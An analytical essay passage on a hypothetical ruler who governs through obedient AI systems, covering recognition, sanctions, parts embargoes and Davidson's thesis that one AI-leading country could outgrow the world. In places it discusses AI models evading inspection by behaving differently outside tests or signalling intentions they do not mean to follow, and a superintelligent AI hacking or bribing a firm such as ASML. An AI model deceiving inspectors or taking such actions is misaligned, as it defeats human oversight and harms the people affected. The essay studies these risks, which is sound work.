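Later work has weakened the theory itself. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser argued in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012) that the usual data on disputes are a poor test, since many of them involved no explicit threat. Using data on demands backed by threats, they found no advantage for democracies. This casts doubt on Weeks's result for personalist regimes too, because she relied on the same kind of data as earlier studies. Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen great-power crises and found little sign that audience costs had decided any of them. Other governments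 often judged a threat by the military balance and by what the threatening country stood to lose.

In work on China published in 2013, Jessica Chen Weiss argued that an autocrat can create a domestic audience by tolerating nationalist protests. Doing so shows foreigners that a concession would be risky, because the crowd might turn on the government. The signal works because the protest could get out of hand, so a solo ruler whose machines could clear any square within minutes would struggle to convince foreigners that a crowd threatened him.

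There is more direct evidence about promises. Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez, in *Autocracies and International Cooperation* (2014), found that single-party regimes cooperated with other states more than personalist and military regimes. They attributed this to single-party leaders being more accountable, less free to change policy and easier for outsiders to observe. This finding probably matters more to a solo ruler than the dispute about threats, since he wants recognition mainly to make agreements.

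The ruler could still make believable promises without an audience at home to hold him to them, provided he would lose something abroad by breaking them. He could deposit gold in the other country's central bank, to be forfeited if he cheated, so that the risk of foreign seizure would make his promise more believable. He could break a large agreement into small exchanges, so that neither side was ever far ahead. He could also give up something that he could not easily get back. Muammar Gaddafi was about as unconstrained as any ruler of his time, but when he renounced his nuclear programme in December 2003, the United States did not have to rely on his word, because American aircraft flew much of the equipment to Tennessee the following month. NATO helped to overthrow him in 2011, which has presumably made other rulers more wary of giving up their weapons.

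### Could he open his machines to inspection?

If AI systems carried out a solo ruler's orders, he could let foreign inspectors examine those systems. No earlier autocrat could offer this, because he relied on generals, whose intentions nobody can examine. If the ruler promised not to send drones across a border, for example, he could install a model trained to refuse such an order and let inspectors check its weights against an agreed copy. They could also test the model with thousands of simulated orders and keep a tamper-proof log of the real ones.

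The inspectors would learn only about the machines he showed them. He might have other drones with a different model, or replace the approved model after they left. Even the approved model might behave differently outside the tests, since nobody can yet reliably read a large model's aims from its weights. The models in *AI Arms and Influence* signalled intentions they did not mean to follow, and a foreign government would read the log with that in mind.

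Inspection would also be dangerous for the ruler, because someone who knows exactly how his machines decide whom to obey may learn how to make them obey someone else. Opening his command system would expose his whole government, whereas an ordinary state that opens a missile base to inspectors exposes one weapon. He could reduce the risk by showing inspectors only the few machines that a promise concerned, which would suit a promise about a particular border or weapon. This would do little to make a promise to honour a thirty-year trade agreement credible, because the doubt there is about what he will want later.

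The ruler could make a stronger commitment by giving the other government some control over his drones, for example by building them so that they could not cross the border without a code that it held. That government might believe such a commitment even if nobody at home could restrain him. But the arrangement would also give a foreign state a veto over part of his army, and he would have to trust that the code did nothing else.

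## How much would a ruler without followers lose by being refused recognition?

A solo ruler who gave a foreign government a veto over his drones to win its trust would be making a large concession. Earlier rulers had good reason to make concessions for acceptance abroad, because it helped them keep power at home. Acceptance brought in money for their supporters, made the regime look likely to last, and discouraged rivals. Much of this help reached the ruler through his followers, so a ruler without followers may have less to lose, though his machines give him needs that earlier rulers did not have.

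### How acceptance abroad has helped rulers at home

Some African rulers after independence had international recognition but little else. In *Why Africa's Weak States Persist*, Jackson and Rosberg (1982) observed that African state institutions were weaker than almost any others, yet nobody had changed the countries' borders by force. They concluded that these countries survived because other states kept treating them as states, even where no effective national government existed. Their later essay, *Sovereignty and underdevelopment*, distinguishes *empirical statehood*, which is having enough authority and power to govern a territory and its people, from *juridical statehood*, the legal standing that other states confer.

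Juridical statehood helped Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire get foreign military support. Rebels based in Angola invaded his main mining province in 1977 and again in 1978, and his army fought badly. France flew in Moroccan troops the first time, and French and Belgian paratroopers came the second time. Mobutu stayed in power until 1997. A solo ruler with a working automated army presumably would not need rescuing from a few thousand rebels, so losing this benefit of recognition would matter little to him.

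Englebert (2009), in *Africa: Unity, Sovereignty, and Sorrow*, argues that international recognition is valuable inside a country because it confers *legal command*, the power to control other people, and take money from them, in the name of the law. An unpaid customs officer in a collapsing state can still charge a trader for a stamp, because the stamp comes from the recognised state. A ruler can therefore reward followers with posts that cost him almost nothing. Englebert argues that so few African regions try to secede because local leaders would lose their share of legal command. A solo ruler would get much less from legal command, because he has few followers to reward and could use machines to stop the trader's lorry without legal authority.

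Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues developed a more general account, *selectorate theory*, in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). Every ruler needs the support of a *winning coalition* of *W* people, drawn from a *selectorate* of *S* people who could belong to one. If he divides *M* in private rewards equally among the coalition, each member gets *M*/*W*. A rival can promise more, but may choose different supporters once in power. In a simple version of the theory, a member who defects has about a *W*/*S* chance of a place in the rival's lasting coalition. If the ruler needs 1,000 people out of a million, that chance is one in a thousand, so he can keep them loyal without giving them everything he has.

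Foreign aid, loans and export income all add to *M*. When foreign governments condemn a ruler, his coalition learns that *M* may soon shrink, which makes a rival's offer look better. But if *W* is zero, the ruler has nobody to pay and a rival has nobody to bribe. For a real solo ruler, *W* would probably not quite reach zero. If three engineers could change whom the machines obeyed, he would have a coalition of three. He could make them extremely rich at little cost, but a foreign intelligence service would need to win over only one of them.

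### Foreign reactions to coups

The first weeks after a coup are a good time to study the effect of foreign opinion, because officers and officials are still deciding whether the new leader will last. Thyne, Powell and colleagues (2018), in *Even Generals Need Friends*, tested whether hostile reactions shorten a coup leader's time in office. They measured domestic and foreign reactions with events data, which record who did what to whom, and tenure with newly coded data on leaders. They concluded that international responses had a "profound influence" on tenure, especially when they came from strong actors. They also found tentative evidence that reactions from individual states mattered most during the Cold War and reactions from international organisations mattered most afterwards.

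Foreign governments may avoid befriending a junta that they expect to fall, which could account for part of the association. The study also does not isolate recognition from other reactions. Every leader in it depended on human soldiers, so it cannot show how a hostile reaction would affect a leader whose soldiers cannot change sides.

Condemnation also seems to affect how coup leaders rule. Thyne and Hitch, in *Democratic versus Authoritarian Coups* (2020), argue that leaders with support from democracies have an incentive to hold elections, while condemned leaders tend towards authoritarianism to survive. If they are right, refusing to recognise a general who had automated only half of his army might encourage him to automate the rest sooner.

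Some condemned regimes try to earn approval instead. Flinchum (2022), in *Staying Compliant or Staying in Office?*, found that governments that took power in coups tend to send more troops on peacekeeping missions, and that those facing negative reactions from abroad send more than other coup governments. She links this to earlier findings that vulnerable regimes use peacekeeping to protect themselves from coups, since it gives soldiers work and pay outside the country. A solo ruler would have no soldiers who might turn against him, so peacekeeping would bring him only goodwill from abroad.

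### Sanctions and personalist dictators

*Dealing with tyranny* (Escribà-Folch and Wright, 2010) examines which kinds of autocrat are destabilised by sanctions. It uses data from 1960 to 1997 and survival models, which estimate a ruler's chance of losing power in the next period given how long they have already ruled. The models also correct for selection, because governments may sanction rulers who already look weak, or resort to sanctions only against rulers too secure to remove in any other way.

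In "Dealing with Tyranny" (2010), Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright found that sanctions made personalist dictators more likely to lose power, whether by regular means or by irregular ones such as coups. Sanctions had little effect on the stability of single-party and military regimes. They argue that personalist rulers and monarchs rely heavily on outside revenue, such as aid and taxes on trade, to pay for patronage, while single-party and military regimes under sanctions could raise more tax at home and spend it on winning people over or repressing them.

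The result is a difference in risk, and individual dictators can stay in power despite a higher risk. LSE Review of Books' *Book Review* (2016), on a later book by the same two political scientists, gives Gaddafi's Libya as the example of a personalist regime. Gaddafi stayed in power under UN sanctions from 1992 until their suspension in 1999, partly because they did not stop him from selling oil. The data also end before the United States and Europe came to rely on sanctions against named individuals and their banks, which may work differently. The reviewer was disappointed that the later book left out monarchies, and the omission matters here because a solo ruler would resemble an absolute monarch in some ways.

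Foreign pressure can also reach a ruler's supporters directly. According to the Belfer Center's *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups*, American pressure reportedly convinced Brazil's generals not to back Jair Bolsonaro's attempts to stay in power in 2022. After President Kais Saied of Tunisia seized extra powers in 2021, the United States cut military aid gradually and only by half, which was not enough to sway Saied or his army.

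Even the value of a friendly state's support seems to depend on how it affects the army. Adam Casey, a political scientist interviewed in Democracy Paradox's *Adam Casey on How Military Aid Can Stabilize and Destabilize Foreign Autocrats* (2024), found that military aid does not always help an allied dictator survive. In an earlier article on client regimes between 1946 and 2010, he found that Soviet sponsorship reduced the risk of collapse but Western sponsorship did not. He attributed the difference to coups, because the Soviet Union made its clients adopt strict controls over their officers, while Western powers left their clients exposed to being overthrown.

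### When nobody is left to defect

Escribà-Folch and Wright found that personalist dictators are especially vulnerable to sanctions, and explained this by their need to pay for patronage. A solo ruler has no patronage to pay for, so by that explanation he would be among the rulers least vulnerable to sanctions. Extrapolating from the finding alone would make him the most vulnerable in history, because he looks like an extreme personalist dictator. The explanation seems the better guide, because a statistical pattern among dictators with followers is weak evidence about a ruler who has none.

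A solo ruler's lack of followers makes his promises less believable, and it would also make it harder for other governments to remove him by cutting his income.

Pressure could still work on the ruler himself. He might give up a weapon or release prisoners to get his money back, even if he was in no danger of losing power. But because he could survive the loss, other governments would probably have to offer him more and threaten him less. They could also target his machines.

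### An illustration with 100 units of revenue

Suppose two rulers each have revenue of 100 units a year. An ordinary ruler must spend 60 on his supporters or they will replace him. A solo ruler must spend 20 on imported parts or his machines will gradually stop working. These numbers are invented and serve only to compare two kinds of pressure.

| What happens | Ordinary ruler (needs 60 for supporters) | Solo ruler (needs 20 for imported parts) |
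|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 40 left over | 80 left over |
| He loses 50 units of revenue | 10 short, so he falls | 30 left over, so he survives |
| Foreign suppliers embargo the parts | 40 left over, so he survives | 100 units but no parts, so he falls when his spares run out |
| Both at once | 10 short, so he falls | 50 units but no parts, so he falls when his spares run out |

The solo ruler can lose 80 per cent of his revenue before he is in trouble, compared with 40 per cent for the ordinary ruler. But the embargo on parts harms the solo ruler more, because he cannot replace them with money and the ordinary ruler does not need them.

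Smugglers get some goods through real embargoes. If they charged the solo ruler three times the normal price, his parts would cost 60 units, which he could afford on a revenue of 100 but not on 50. He could pay up to five times the normal price with his full revenue, but only two and a half times with half of it. Cutting his income and embargoing his parts therefore work much better together than either does alone, at least if smugglers are willing to sell to him.

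The example also treats all revenue as interchangeable, which makes the solo ruler's position look stronger than it is. An ordinary ruler can pay many of his supporters in local currency, land or jobs. Foreign manufacturers of robot parts will want dollars, gold or something else they can use. Suppose that 55 of the solo ruler's 100 units come from exports and the rest from taxes in local currency. If he loses 50 units of export income, he still has 50 units in total, but foreign suppliers will accept only 5 of them, and he needs 20. He would have to draw on his reserves or spare parts. A solo ruler in the Taliban's position would have the same problem with Afghanistan's customs revenue, which he could collect for years without earning any foreign currency.

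Non-recognition mostly costs a ruler official money, while recognised governments can face embargoes too. So a solo ruler could probably withstand non-recognition better than an ordinary ruler could, but an embargo on machine parts would probably hurt him more. A foreign government that wanted to weaken him would achieve more by persuading his suppliers to stop selling him parts than by refusing to recognise him.

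### What he would still want from other states

A solo ruler would still need foreign supplies, and money matters to him largely because it buys them. He could stockpile chips to some extent, but robots and their batteries wear out sooner. Recognition makes him look like an ordinary customer and lets him sign the long-term agreements that a cautious manufacturer may want, though it does not guarantee delivery.

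Safety from arrest and attack matters more to a ruler without followers than to one with colleagues, because his capture could end his government. Recognition helps protect him from both, but it protects him least against the great powers that are most able to reach him.

He may also want goods for the population. He could stay in power without providing them, because machines could keep order even among people who had no foreign medicine. But if he cares about his people, he may lose more from isolation over time. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, models what happens when poor countries adopt advanced AI some years after rich ones. Because the rich countries are growing so fast, a fixed delay produces a widening gap in income. In the essay's central scenario, incomes in the developing world end up at about a fifth of the level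 they would otherwise reach. A solo ruler could have a fully automated police force while his country's farms and factories went without foreign technology for years.

Some rulers want status as well, even when it does nothing for their security. In December 1977 Jean-Bédel Bokassa, already dictator of the Central African Republic, crowned himself emperor at a cost of about $20 million. He invited foreign monarchs, but no reigning monarch came. A ruler who had obedient machines instead of followers might want the respect of other rulers even more, because there would be nobody at home he cared to impress. That would give their governments some influence over him, though this influence would depend entirely on his personality.

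The table ranks supplies, money and safety by how much a solo ruler would need other states for them, with 1 as the greatest need. Status and goods for the population rank below these in every case because he can keep power without them, though a ruler who cared strongly about either might put it first. The order is a judgment based on the cases in earlier sections.

| Case | Supplies | Money | Safety | What refusal of recognition would cost him |
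|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent, large state | 1 | 2 | 3 | Little, since few governments could afford to refuse |
| Incumbent, small state | 1 | 2 | 3 | A good deal of money, but refusal is unlikely |
| Seizure, large state | 1 | 2 | 3 | Accounts abroad, and some loss of trust among suppliers |
| Seizure, small state | 2 | 3 | 1 | Possibly his rule, if a rival can invite a foreign army |
| New state, large | 2 | 3 | 1 | Legal protection of his borders, which his arsenal may partly replace |
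| New state, small | 2 | 3 | 1 | Legal protection of his borders, official loans and most treaties |

For an unrecognized ruler, the main difference between a large state and a small one is the risk of foreign intervention. After a seizure in a great power, few foreign armies would dare to intervene for the ousted government, so the new ruler would worry mainly about imports and perhaps about a rival who, like Guaidó, claimed the state's money abroad. In a small state, intervention is a real danger, and the officers who ruled Haiti left only when a far stronger army was coming. The founder of a large new state also risks being attacked, because whatever remains of the country he left may try to take the territory back.

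A founder needs recognition less for money than for getting his border accepted. He needs money badly, but he can earn some through trade without being recognised, as Rhodesia did for fourteen years. He has no comparable way to make other governments accept his border. For the founder of a small state, a patron that would both sell him parts and deter his neighbours might be worth more than recognition by a dozen distant states.

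### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

All of this assumes that the ruler needs things other countries have. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he calls speculative and tentative, Davidson considers how the leading country in AI might escape that dependence by growing until it produced nearly all of the world's output. It could then dominate without attacking anyone. A solo ruler of such a country might not care whether other countries recognised him.

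Economies have recently grown roughly exponentially. If two countries grow at the same rate, one with eight times the other's output will still have eight times as much later. Davidson thinks this could change if AI and robots could do all human work. A country could then use its output to build more of these workers, which would produce more output, and its growth rate would rise. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect growth to accelerate that much.

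His charts use the equation *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is starting output, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. Under this equation, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output, so the bigger economy always grows faster. Suppose one country starts with 60 units of output and the rest of the world with 40, and they neither trade nor copy each other. By the time the leader has doubled to 120, the rest has reached 60, and the leader's share has risen from 60 to 67 per cent. When the leader reaches 600, the rest has 100. When it reaches 6,000, the rest has about 118, and the leader's share is 98 per cent. The equation eventually produces infinite output, so it can describe only a limited period before physical constraints slow the leader down.

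Countries that trade freely grow more like one economy, so a leader with a quarter of world output would lose to the other three-quarters if they traded with one another. Davidson concludes that the leader needs more than half. The United States has about a quarter, but he notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. A quarter share cannot rise eightfold, but the figure makes sense if the ratio of American output to everyone else's does. That ratio would rise from one-third to eight-thirds, giving the United States about 73 per cent of world output.

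No country makes everything it needs, but Davidson argues that a leading country with more than half of world output could withstand a painful end to trade. If ending trade cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, the leader's share of world output would not change. The leader could also reduce trade gradually, or threaten to end it to get better terms.

He finds it harder to answer the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. Selling access to an AI system helps foreigners imitate it, and buyers abroad can take apart any robot they are sold. American companies would also want to sell AI services to German factories, which would then make the new robots in Germany. To prevent this, the leader's government would have to forbid many profitable sales. The American government has been aiming for nearly the opposite. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence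 and the Great Divergence* (2026) recalls how industrialising countries pulled away from the rest, and it treats technology exports as a way to achieve American dominance.

A solo ruler would be better placed to forbid those sales than an elected president. Davidson suggests that a small group might forbid them after a coup, because obedient AI systems running the government and much of the economy could block the trades that spread technology. A solo ruler would also have less to fear from the precedent, having no partners who might worry about being shut out next. If 51 of 100 equal partners shut out the other 49, 26 of the 51 might later shut out the remaining 25, and partners who foresee this may refuse to shut anyone out.

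An online commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* who had worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, argued that Davidson was too cautious. If AI made a country's research a hundred times faster, human engineers elsewhere would take months or years to copy its products, which would be obsolete by then. A six-month lead would equal about fifty years of ordinary progress. On this view, even a small nation could outgrow the world if it had a big enough head start and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo.

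Davidson replied that other countries would have capable AI to help them copy, and that firms with rare knowledge could hold out for a large share of the profits. ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, could wait six months and work with the leader's competitor. His critic answered that a superintelligent AI could hack ASML, buy it, bribe its employees to leave, or pay its suppliers to work for the leader instead. Davidson doubted that hacking would work, because such firms keep their secrets on offline machines and in their employees' heads. Neither has evidence from an economy growing nearly this fast, so much of the disagreement is about how quickly robots could build more robots.

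Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment objected that the United States cannot dominate Russia or North Korea, even though its economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, because both could answer with nuclear weapons. Davidson accepted that his essay had overlooked this. The main reply in the discussion is that a country so far ahead might eventually develop the means to disable its opponents' nuclear forces, which is possible but very speculative. The objection matters less to a ruler who merely wants to ignore other governments. Such a ruler could do without Russia's acceptance even if he could not dominate Russia, as long as he could supply himself and deter an attack.

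Davidson adds that an early lead could become permanent in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 60 per cent of world output might get only 60 per cent of the solar system's resources, unless the first to arrive could take nearly everything. A Forethought podcast discusses why SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the United States about 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once it is flying, which would make a lopsided race more likely. But building industry in space would take much more than launch capacity, and a ruler would need that industry before he could replace his suppliers on Earth.

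The head of an AI company might try to do all this without a country. In Davidson's example, a company with $1 trillion of machines and factories that doubled every month would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the rest of the world's roughly $400 trillion. He thinks monthly doubling is unlikely soon after AI first matches human workers. The online discussion persuaded him that the scenario was more plausible than he had thought, but he would still bet against it.

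For a solo ruler, the argument's most important condition is that nobody attacks or embargoes him. Other governments could still stop him until his economy could manage without foreign machines and minerals, so he would have the most reason to want their acceptance during that period. An incumbent would already have it, and his suppliers might keep filling his orders without knowing what they were for. Someone who had just seized power would be asking the same suppliers to trust him while their governments were deciding whether to deal with him.
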